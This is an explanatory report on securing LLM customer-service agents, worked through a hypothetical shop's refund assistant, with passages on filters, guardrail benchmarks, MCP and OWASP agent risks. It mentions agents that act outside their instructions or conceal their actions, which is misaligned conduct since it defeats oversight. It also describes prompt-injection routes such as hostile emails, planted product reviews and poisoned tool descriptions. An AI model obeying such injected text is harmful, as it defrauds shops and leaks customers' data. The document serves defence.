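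OWASP, SANS, NIST, the CSA, CIS, CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) in April 2026 to reduce duplication in their work. They plan to tell each other about upcoming work and agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". OWASP's AI Exchange, which convened the first meeting, contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across frameworks. Shared definitions would help, but the founding announcement sets no deadlines, and such a loose group probably cannot make a member withdraw a document that repeats another's.

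### What a mapping proves

A mapping is evidence that two documents address the same subject. When mapping its 247 objectives, the CSA also judged whether another framework covers each one fully (no gap), partly or not at all (full gap). Bregkou gives the totals.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
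| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These figures measure how much of the AICM appears in the other framework, not the reverse. A company could therefore meet all 247 objectives and still break a rule in the EU AI Act that has no counterpart among them. Catteddu said in 2025 that the CSA would add reverse mappings, which are the right tool for finding such omissions.

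The CSA's overall ratings involve further judgement. It rates its alignment with AIUC-1 as high and with the EU AI Act as only moderate, although AIUC-1 has more full gaps. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Excluding those 97 objectives, only 7 of the remaining 150 have a full gap. But Bregkou also says that the EU AI Act and NIST's framework leave infrastructure security to others, and the CSA doesn't make the same allowance when rating them.

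No mapping can show whether the shop's filter works. Someone at the shop can use a crosswalk to find the right control in each of ten frameworks, then copy the same untested answer into all of them.

### Adoption, effect and the case for audits

The public evidence on adoption consists mainly of early examples. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2025). When the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched the scheme, it reported that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry. Technology suppliers with large corporate clients have good reason to seek certificates, so these examples are weak evidence of use among ordinary deployers. The best available coverage figures are gap counts that the CSA produced about its own framework.

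SANS links conflicting guidance to "real incidents", but the survey results it cites concern skills, not the number of frameworks. In its 2026 workforce research, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. SANS's announcement gives no sample size, and SANS sells training, so it benefits when companies worry about a skills shortage.

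CoSAI lists lower risk and faster responses from suppliers among its framework's benefits, and the CSA promotes STAR for AI as a way to build customers' confidence. Neither presents a study comparing incidents at companies that adopted its framework with incidents at similar companies that did not, or any other data linking certification to fewer incidents.

Such a study would need many companies. If 5% of uncertified deployers suffer a serious leak each year and certification halves the rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. They would also have to adjust for bias, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification and audited companies may notice more of their own leaks. The CSA plans benchmarking in the second half of 2027 for a new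 annex on catastrophic AI risks, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). Comparing companies' controls would be useful, but researchers would still need incident data to measure certification's effect.

The argument for audits therefore rests on how they work. An outsider may question assumptions that the shop's engineers no longer notice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) advises companies to make a person or team responsible for every finding and to test the repair afterwards. Audits also help buyers such as the shop, which cannot send its own inspectors to the model developer or the cloud host.

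The main objection is that audits reward paperwork. Many of the CSA's audit steps begin by checking that a policy exists and is reviewed every year, which a company can arrange without making its assistant any safer. Automated grading could make this worse. When the CSA introduced Valid-AI-ted for cloud providers in 2025, members could resubmit their answers without limit and others up to ten times, as Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) reported. Providers also received a score for each question. A company can use those scores to find and fix weaknesses, but it can also just rewrite its answers until they pass, and software that reads only the answers may not detect the difference.

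The objection is strongest against self-assessment and weakest against audits that include attacks on the live system, which several AICM controls call for. A small shop that can afford only one of these should pay a tester to try to extract another customer's order, and repeat the test whenever the model or the search changes. It can write the policy afterwards, when it knows which measures worked.

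## Filters and data controls around the model

When a customer's email arrives, the shop can check it at several points before money moves or a reply goes out. Some of these checks are guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that examine its inputs or outputs. Others are ordinary limits and access rights. The table lists the checks in the order they apply to a request.

| Control | What goes in | What comes out |
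|---|---|---|
| Authentication and rate limits | The sender's login; the number and length of recent requests | The request goes ahead, waits or stops |
| Input classifier | The text of the email | A score for how suspicious it is, and a decision to pass, block or review it |
| Separation of text | The system prompt, the email and retrieved documents | One input, with labels on the untrusted parts |
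| Access check | The verified customer number and the search request | Only the records that this customer may see |
| Refusal training | The whole input | A reply, a tool call or a refusal |
| Output classifier | The reply, sometimes together with the email | A decision to send, block or replace the reply |
| Output handling | The reply or tool call | Plain text on a page, a valid request to another program, or an error |

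### Accounts, request limits and spending limits

Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the shop needs better proof of identity before it looks up an order. It could ask customers to write from their account page. This fails if a thief has a customer's password, and it does nothing about dishonest customers who are verified.

OWASP advises limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time, Infosecurity Magazine reports. But the cost of a request depends on its length. Suppose the model costs $3 per million tokens and the shop accepts 20 emails an hour from each account. An attacker with 100 accounts can send 10,000 emails in five hours without exceeding any account's limit. If each email is 100,000 tokens long, the bill is $3,000. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 guide therefore also calls for token-based controls, spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop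 a runaway agent.

The software has to check the spending cap before it calls the model. *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns that cloud billing systems can report spending weeks late, when the only remedy left is to turn the feature off. A cap also lets an attacker shut the assistant down for everyone by using up the shop's daily budget. The shop can limit this by giving each account a smaller cap and sending emails to employees when the main budget runs out.

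### Input classifiers and rare attacks

An input classifier is usually a small model that gives each email a score. The shop chooses the threshold above which its software acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more emails from honest customers. For example, an ordinary message such as "Please ignore my last email, I gave you the wrong order number" resembles an injected instruction. A classifier that reads only incoming emails will miss an instruction in a product review, so the shop should run retrieved documents through it too.

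Because attacks are rare, most alarms from even an accurate classifier are false. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

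Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%. Catching more attacks barely changes this share. If the classifier caught 99% of attacks, 990 of 10,980 flags would be right, which is still about 9%. Reducing the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, has much more effect. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 49% of flags would be right.

The shop should therefore be careful about how its software handles flagged emails. If the software deletes them, nearly 10,000 honest customers get no answer. If employees spend one minute reading each flagged email, they need about 182 hours. A less burdensome option is to let the assistant answer flagged emails without access to the refund tool, so that an honest customer waits only a short time for an employee to approve her refund.

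### Labels, access rights and secrets

The software can put markers around the email and each retrieved document, and the system prompt can tell the model to treat marked text as data. The model may still follow instructions inside the markers, for the reasons David C gives. Labels also fail if the software leaves text from any source unmarked. For example, if the assistant saves notes about a customer and later reads them back as trusted text, one hostile email can affect every later conversation with her. Labels take little effort to add and are worth using, but the shop should not rely on them to protect anything valuable.

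The same reasoning applies to access rights. A shop could let the search return any customer's order and use the system prompt to tell the assistant to discuss only the sender's own. If the model obeys this instruction in 99.9% of attempts to break it, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of at least one leak. A database that checks the customer number returns only that customer's orders, however persuasive the email is, so the model never receives other customers' records and cannot reveal them.

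This works only if the search program passes on the verified customer's identity with each request. If it connects through one account that can read every order, the database has no basis for refusing any of them.

Retrieved documents need the same check when several customers' files share an index. Each passage needs to carry the access rights of its source document, and the software has to update those rights when they change. It should also apply them before ranking passages by similarity. If it picks the five closest passages from all customers' files and then removes the forbidden ones, it may return nothing even though the customer's own file contains the answer.

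Access checks fail when someone mislabels a record or gives the search program administrator rights. They also do not stop prompt injection through documents the customer is allowed to read, such as product reviews.

The model receives the system prompt with every request, so no access check can keep the prompt's contents from it. OWASP warns against including passwords, and SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers to leave out database connection details and internal role structures as well. A leaked password is the most harmful because an attacker can use it to log in to the database directly, bypassing every control around the model. Revealing a $50 refund limit does little harm if the payment system enforces it, but if the limit is stated only in the prompt, an attacker learns which rule to persuade the model to ignore.

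Attackers can learn useful things from the prompt besides passwords. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) draws on research by the internet security company Akamai into more than 170 real assistants. Assistants that resisted a direct request for sensitive information could still reveal which tools and knowledge sources they used, which helps an attacker plan. Akamai has a commercial interest in this finding because it intends to offer its customers a detector for such probing. But a shop can act on the finding for free by going through its system prompt line by line and asking what would happen if that line appeared on its website.

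### The model's refusals and the check on its replies

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. The shop gets this protection with the model, and because the model processes the whole input, it can use context that a small classifier may miss. But the training covers harms that the developer anticipated, not the shop's returns policy. A refund request looks harmless whether it comes from a customer or a thief, so the model is unlikely to refuse it. A model can also refuse harmless requests, such as when a worried customer asks whether her damaged battery could explode.

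An output classifier checks the reply before the customer sees it. It can catch attacks that the input classifier missed, because a reply full of card numbers is suspicious even if the email looked harmless. It works badly if the software displays the reply word by word, since the customer may read the harmful part before the classifier has finished. It also misses data that leaves through a tool call or a log, and Respan notes that even the timing and length of replies can reveal information.

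### The program that receives the output

Any program that receives the model's output should treat it as untrusted. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model as any other user and encoding its output for the place where it will appear. On a web page, encoding makes the browser display code instead of running it. For a database, the program sends the model's text as a parameter of a fixed query, which protects the database even though parameterised queries cannot protect the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises developers to check output against an expected format and never to run it automatically.

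Encoding fails when text is used somewhere other than the place it was encoded for. Text that is safe on a web page may still be dangerous in a database query or in a programmer's terminal, which OWASP's 2026 entry now covers, according to Invicti. The shop might encode replies correctly on its website but forget to do so in its templated emails, which OWASP links to phishing.

A format check also cannot tell whether a claim is true. If a customer falsely says a kettle arrived broken, a request to refund $40 on that real order still passes the check, so the shop also needs limits on the refund tool.

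### How well guardrails perform

*SoK* (2025) proposes a standard way to evaluate filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The method measures how many attacks a filter misses, how many harmless requests it flags, how much extra memory it uses and how much delay it adds. The delay is the average response time with the filter minus the average without it.

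In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) evaluated 33 systems from 17 developers using similar measures, but with cost instead of memory. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. They point out that an earlier comparison came from a vendor whose own products led most of the categories.

Which type of filter works best depends on the task. For harmful content, the best specialised filters and the best general-purpose LLMs both caught 93–96%, with similarly low false-positive rates, but the specialised filters were typically about five times faster. General-purpose LLMs did better on jailbreaks, with higher median detection on three of four datasets, although the leading commercial models cost 10 to 100 times more. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. The prompt-injection results matter most for the shop, since a filter that recognises hate speech well may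 do nothing about refund fraud. Real emails will probably also cause more errors than the content tests did, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and their input test had only 300 harmless samples.

Waibl and colleagues compare two imaginary filters to show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. One catches 95% of attacks, costs $1 a call and adds three seconds. The other catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and adds 100 milliseconds. On the shop's million requests, the first would cost $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. The first would stop 50 more attacks, at an extra cost of almost $20,000 each. That is far too much to prevent a $120 refund fraud, though it could be worth paying to prevent a $400,000 data theft.

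False-positive rates vary even more than detection rates. The table combines results from *GuardrailAgent* (2026), *HE-Guardrail* (2026), *TRACE* (2026) and *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which each used different harmless text. The last column applies each rate to the shop's million requests, assuming the filter also catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks.

| Filter | Harmless text | Wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
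|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Test set in *GuardrailAgent* | 0.1% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | The same set | 0.6% | 14% |
| Llama Guard | 1,805 prompts in *HE-Guardrail*, many chosen to provoke refusals | 1.83% | 5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Test set in *GuardrailAgent* | 2.2% | 4% |
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts in *TRACE* | 9.11% | 1% |
| A general classifier with no training for the task | 238 legal questions with sensitive words in *COGNIT-Guard* | 35.71% | 0.3% |

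These figures can't be used to rank the filters, because a set of everyday questions is much easier than a set of legal questions about crimes. A low rate may also mean that a filter rarely flags anything, including attacks. *HE-Guardrail* gives this explanation for two filters that flagged fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard. Among the 18 models in *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances between catching unsafe prompts and allowing harmless ones, but still missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts.

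*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several classifiers flagged none of 125 harmless queries. However, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 2.9%, which would mean about 29,000 wrong flags in the shop's million requests.

A filter can be useless on difficult examples. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard's prompt-injection detector on attacks and on harmless prompts that resembled them. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, the detector caught no attacks. At 5%, it caught 0.29% of attacks, whereas flagging 5% of prompts at random would have caught about 5%. A shop should therefore test a filter on its own customers' emails, including angry and confusing ones, before buying it.

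The delay a filter adds matters less for email than for live chat. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds and a mean of 104, but one request in 20 took 571 milliseconds or longer. If an agent makes 20 model calls to answer one email and the filter checks each call, the filter adds about two seconds on average.

Measurements on real traffic are rarer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added filters to the company's own models and measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the filters needed 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces the computation needed by using two stages. A simple check first examines the model's internal signals, and a second check that takes more computation runs only when needed. Of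 the four designs the paper compares, this one had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per thousand red-teaming queries and used the least computation. Both papers evaluate Anthropic's own system, and organisations cannot buy these filters separately to use with another company's model.

### Two filters together

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, a second may catch some of them. How many depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that examine the same input:

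missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the pair misses 1% + ρ × 9% of attacks. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the pair misses 1%, or 10 of the shop's 1,000 attacks. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1 and the pair misses 10%, so the second filter adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%.

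Vendors who multiply miss rates together assume that ρ is 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this kind of estimate on seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded against the full stack than the separate measurements predicted. They could not attribute the overlap to particular pairs of safeguards, because some harmful requests were easier to get through whatever the defence. The models are old and the attacks were automated, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

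A second filter also adds false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the other, and the software blocks anything either one flags, it blocks about 19,900 harmless requests instead of 9,990. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%, although they had set several of its layers to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

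As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. A published detection rate is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of performance in deployment.

A second control that relies on different information will therefore usually help the shop more than a second classifier that reads the same email. The database check uses the customer's verified account and ignores the email's wording, so wording that gets past the classifier does not help an attacker pass the check.

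## Limits on what agents can do

Some hostile emails will get past any filter, so the shop also has to limit the damage its assistant can do when it reads one. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns developers not to build powerful tools on the assumption that the model will use them safely. It calls trained refusals and safety classifiers "not ironclad", because attackers can manipulate even capable models, models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, and a company may later switch to a weaker model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

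The shop's assistant breaks this rule because it reads emails from strangers and then pays refunds. The shop can redesign the assistant, limit the amount of each refund, or both.

### Limits on the refund tool

The riskiest refund tool would let the model send any command to the payment system, so a single injected instruction could cause a payment of any amount to any card. CoSAI recommends giving each tool a single, clearly defined purpose. The shop's tool could accept only an order number and an item, and the payment code would look up the price and refund the card used for the order. The model could then choose neither the amount nor the recipient. A thief who had stolen a customer's password could not collect the refund either, since it would go to the customer's card.

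The table shows how further limits could work. The amounts are invented.

| Limit | What ordinary code does | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Accepts an order and an item; looks up the price and card | Claim refunds on goods he bought |
| Customer's own permissions | Checks that the verified customer placed the order | Use his own account |
| Cap per customer | Pays up to $50 a month automatically | Take $50 a month per account |
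| Cap for the whole shop | Pays up to $3,000 a day automatically | Use up the day's budget |
| Human approval | Holds any refund above a cap until an employee approves it | Deceive the employee |
| Log | Records the email, the tool call and the decision | Keep money paid before anyone reads the log |

A buyer could get around a limit on each refund by claiming that ten $45 kettles all arrived broken, but the $50 cap per customer stops him after the first refund. A saboteur could get around that cap by planting a product review with instructions for the assistant to refund everyone who asks about that kettle. If 1,000 customers ask, the shop could lose $45,000 without any of them exceeding $50. The daily cap limits this loss to $3,000 a day, or $21,000 if nobody reads the log for a week.

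The payment code has to check the cap and record the refund in one step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the code adds either to the total.

### Agent identity and delegated credentials

Like the order database, the payment code has to know which customer the assistant is acting for. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes how an attacker could get an invoice agent that uses a shared account to alter supplier records and make fraudulent payments. The company's log wouldn't show whether a person or a program acted.

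CoSAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and separating its own rights from the rights it exercises for someone else. A token, which is a digital credential that expires, carries these delegated rights and names both parties. For the cracked kettle, the process could work like this:

1. The customer logs in and writes from her account page.
2. The login system issues a token that names her and the assistant, covers refunds on her orders and expires after a few minutes.
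3. When the model requests a refund, the assistant's software sends the token and the assistant's own credential to the payment system.
4. The payment code checks that this assistant may issue refunds and that this customer placed the order.
5. The code pays or refuses, and logs both identities.

The software should keep the token out of the model's input, where a hostile email could get the model to reveal it.

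When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, CoSAI recommends that the delegated rights narrow at each step and never exceed those of the person who granted them. If the shop's assistant calls a fraud-checking agent, that agent could receive permission to read one order but not to refund it. If the shop cancels the customer's token, every token derived from it should stop working.

In CoSAI's example rule for an invoice agent, the payment system accepts a request only if the agent and the employee have the right roles, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. Larger payments need further approval.

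Identity checks don't prevent prompt injection. A manipulated assistant still has a valid token, and the payment system will accept a fraudulent refund that meets every condition. CoSAI suggests that tokens can also include the agent's intent, such as processing an invoice. This helps only if ordinary code sets the intent rather than the model, because an attacker who controls the model's output could supply whatever intent the rule requires.

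CoSAI also wants high-assurance agents to prove that they are running an approved version of their code and model. An organisation that rents its model from a provider can prove this only for its own code.

The assistant handles money and personal data, so it belongs in CoSAI's strictest class, which calls for short-lived identities, continuous checks and human involvement. A small shop may struggle to build all of this, but CoSAI's first phase is more manageable. In that phase, the shop would register every agent, stop using shared accounts and log every action. Even this would put it ahead of many others, since CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* reports that most deployments cannot trace authorisation through every step of a request. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper on the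 same problem, was open for public comment until 2 April 2026.

### The Model Context Protocol

MCP lets a company connect a model to tools without writing a new kind of connection for each one. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the company's application contains a client that connects to it. The client first requests a list of available tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and input formats, which the application gives to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the request to the server and returns the result.

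The shop could use MCP to add a courier's parcel-tracking tool. The model also reads the tool's description, so an attacker can hide instructions there, which CoSAI calls tool poisoning. For example, the description might include an instruction to send the customer's home address with every tracking request, and the model might follow it even though the customer's email is harmless.

CoSAI's paper, announced on 27 January in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), groups threats into twelve categories. The table gives one example from each category and summarises CoSAI's recommendations.

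| Category | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and identity | An attacker impersonates an agent | Agent identity, delegated credentials |
| Access control | A server takes an action that the user did not authorise | Narrow permissions |
| Input validation | A request contains a command that the server runs | Strict input formats, isolation |
| Boundary between data and instructions | A tool description contains hidden instructions | Filtering, separation of text |
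| Data protection | A tool sends private data to an outsider | Access control, isolation |
| Integrity | A harmful tool has almost the same name as a trusted one | Digital signatures |
| Sessions and transport | Someone intercepts messages between client and server | Encryption |
| Network isolation | One company's data reaches another through a shared server | Separate networks and environments |
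| Trust and privilege design | A developer relies on the model to use a powerful tool safely | Single-purpose tools, clear approval screens |
| Resource limits | An attacker triggers thousands of paid calls | Rate and size limits |
| Supply chain and lifecycle | An employee installs an unapproved server | An inventory and approval process |
| Logging and monitoring | An agent's harmful actions look like normal work | Logs of prompts, tool calls and decisions |

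Most of these threats are familiar to security engineers. CoSAI classes 19 of the 34 threats in its numbered list as conventional, eight as known threats that MCP changes or worsens, and seven as specific to MCP. The incidents it describes show a similar mix. Two of them, as described, did not involve anyone manipulating a model: a failure to separate customers' data in Asana's AI service, which affected up to 1,000 companies in 2025, and an access flaw in a WordPress plugin, which affected more than 100,000 sites.

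The Supabase case is the closest to the shop's. CoSAI describes it as a demonstration in which researchers used instructions in a support ticket. The attack therefore needed both hostile text and a coding tool with excessive permissions.

CoSAI recommends that MCP servers exchange a user's token for one with fewer rights rather than pass the original on to other services. It also recommends using a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, for servers that access files or execute commands. Many companies use containers, which package a program with the other software it needs, but CoSAI warns against relying on containers alone as a strong barrier.

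Companies should also install only approved servers with valid digital signatures. A signature shows who published a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may still have written a harmful description. A courier that runs its own server could change the description after the shop approves it, so the shop should save the approved description and have its software block the tool if the description changes.

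Anthropic developed MCP and sponsors CoSAI, and its employees helped write and edit the paper. They know the protocol well, but the paper is not an independent judgement on whether to use MCP. A shop with only two tools of its own could connect them directly and avoid some of these risks.

### The OWASP Top 10 for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The table condenses definitions from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and from the summary by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The shop examples are invented.

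| Entry | What goes wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | A delivery question turns into a refund |
| ASI02: Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | It refunds the whole order for one broken item |
| ASI03: Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses or leaks credentials | It uses an employee's login to read every order |
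| ASI04: Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or prompt is harmful | A parcel-tracking tool copies addresses |
| ASI05: Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | An attachment starts a program on the shop's server |
| ASI06: Memory and context poisoning | Stored text corrupts later decisions | A saved note says a customer always gets full refunds |
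| ASI07: Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent accepts a forged message | A fake "fraud check passed" message releases a payment |
| ASI08: Cascading failures | One error spreads through automated steps | A wrong delivery record triggers hundreds of refunds |
| ASI09: Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | A summary hides an earlier refund |
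| ASI10: Rogue agents | The agent acts outside its instructions or conceals what it does | It pays refunds that nobody requested |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that early adopters have experienced these risks and that they are not theoretical. Their summary names an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for credential abuse, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Those four risks are plausible, but the summary gives less reason to think they are common.

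The list is useful for finding gaps, but the shop does not need ten separate defences. A daily refund cap limits the loss from an injected email, a forged message or a malfunction, because the payment code applies the cap whatever the reason for the model's request. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. For example, the shop's assistant could answer delivery questions by itself but only prepare large refunds for an employee to approve.

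A principle like this is hard to audit, because two assessors may disagree about how much autonomy a task needs. On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard alongside its new Top 10 for LLM applications. A standard can settle such disagreements only if its requirements are specific enough to test. For example, an assessor can test whether software outside the model enforces a spending limit, but not whether an assistant has "appropriate" autonomy.

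### Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

Spending limits reduce the damage from a successful injection. Some designs can prevent hostile text from determining which tool the assistant uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs and discuss the trade-offs of each.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the deployer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
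| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not read the results | Choose the wrong action from the list | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call | Tasks in which the data determines the next step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document | Tasks that cannot be split up this way |
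| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Change the text that the second model produces | Tasks in which the first model needs to see the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read untrusted text | Change the text that the program handles | Tasks that the program cannot plan for |
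| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words after the model has turned them into a request | Affect the original request | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

In the dual LLM design, the model without tools returns its result under a label, such as "address 1". The model with tools can request a message to "address 1" without receiving the address. Ordinary software inserts the address when it carries out the request, so hostile text near the address never reaches the model with tools.

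Debenedetti and colleagues built a "code, then execute" system in 2025. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model writes a program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries and emails the result to the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a tool call, but it can change the text of the email.

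This protection depends on the user being honest. The calendar's owner has no reason to attack his own assistant, but the shop's customer may be a thief, and her email is both the request and the untrusted text. If the model makes its plan after reading the email, a hostile customer can influence the plan. For a routine task such as a refund, the shop's engineers can write the program themselves:

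1. Code finds the orders placed by the verified customer, and she selects the item.
2. A model without tools reads her email and returns "damaged", "late" or "other".
3. If the answer is "damaged", code requests a refund through the limited payment tool.
4. If the answer is "late", code sends the delivery status.
5. If the answer is "other" or anything unexpected, an employee reads the email.

An injected instruction can now do little more than change "late" to "damaged". The customer could get the same result by lying about the kettle, so prompt injection gives her almost no extra power. The refund caps limit how much she can gain by lying.

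Limiting an agent to a fixed set of actions makes it less flexible. When a shop's agent handles only certain categories of email, a customer who wants half her money back because a lid is missing, or who asks about two orders at once, has to wait for an employee. If the shop gets 10,000 emails a month and a fifth don't fit the categories, answering those at three minutes each takes employees 100 hours a month. The shop can add categories as it learns what customers ask for, but every new action needs its own limits.

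Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to a furniture shop's chatbot and recommend the action selector and context minimisation. They assume that the chatbot does not retrieve product reviews, so hostile text is unlikely to come from its knowledge base. The kettle shop's assistant does retrieve reviews, so its owner should leave them out when the assistant handles refunds. Context minimisation also protects an honest customer who pastes in text from a malicious website. That text could contain an instruction to put her order details into a link that sends them to the attacker when she clicks it. If the software removes the pasted text before the model writes its reply, the model cannot follow the instruction.

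The evidence for these designs is mainly a logical argument about which paths an attack can take. In the case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe in words how the designs reduce usefulness, but do not measure how many tasks fail. Their security argument is strong for attacks that need a blocked path, such as an email instructing the agent to call a tool that is not in its program, but it assumes that the surrounding code has no mistakes and that no other path exists.

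Hostile data can still do harm through permitted paths. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such data may corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent ignores every injected instruction. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes that databases enforce rules about where data may go, so that the rules still apply when an agent makes a bad decision. A shop could use such a rule to keep one customer's address out of messages to other customers, no matter which program requested the address.

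### What human approval can catch

An employee who reviews requests can catch suspicious ones that fall within a spending cap. She might see that a customer has reported five broken kettles this year, or that the courier has not yet delivered the order. She cannot tell from the records whether a delivered kettle arrived cracked, so approval works better against requests that contradict the records than against plausible lies.

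The approval screen should therefore show the order, delivery status and refund history directly from the database, and the amount and recipient directly from the payment system. If it shows only the model's explanation, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the employee reads. Even careful reviewers can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of secret data encoded in an email with invisible characters.

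People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many. CoSAI calls this approval fatigue and warns that attackers can cause it by flooding a user with requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The shop can measure the problem by adding fake fraudulent requests to the queue and counting how many of them employees approve. The payment system must recognise these fake requests and never pay them.

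The threshold has a large effect on workload. Suppose the shop pays 24,000 refunds a year, 2,400 of them above $50, and each check takes two minutes. Employees would need 800 hours to check every refund but only 80 hours to check those above $50. At $25 an hour, checking every refund would cost $20,000, and checking only the larger ones would cost $2,000. If the 40 frauds in the shop's threat model cost $120 each and employees catch 75% of them, the checks save $3,600, which is enough to justify checking the larger refunds but not all of them. If tired employees catch only 25%, the saving falls to $1,200, and even checking only the larger refunds loses money.

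A fraudster who learns the threshold can buy kettles for $49 and avoid the employee's check. The monthly cap limits how often he can do this from one account, and the shop can also send a random sample of small refunds for approval. Sampling 5% of the other 21,600 refunds would add 1,080 checks a year, which would take 36 hours.

Approval also fails if users can turn it off. CoSAI notes that MCP applications generally let users disable the confirmation prompt, and recommends locking this setting or having the server request confirmation itself. The shop's payment system should hold large refunds until an employee approves them through a separate login that the assistant cannot use. It should also tie each approval to one order, item and amount, so that the assistant cannot use it for another refund.

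## How a deployment is tested for safety and security

A refund cap protects the shop only if the payment code really enforces it, so the shop has to test the finished assistant. The main guides differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure, which for the shop looks like this:

1. The shop decides what to test, which outcomes are unacceptable and how often it can tolerate each one.
2. Testers write cases, including hostile emails, planted product reviews and ordinary requests from honest customers.
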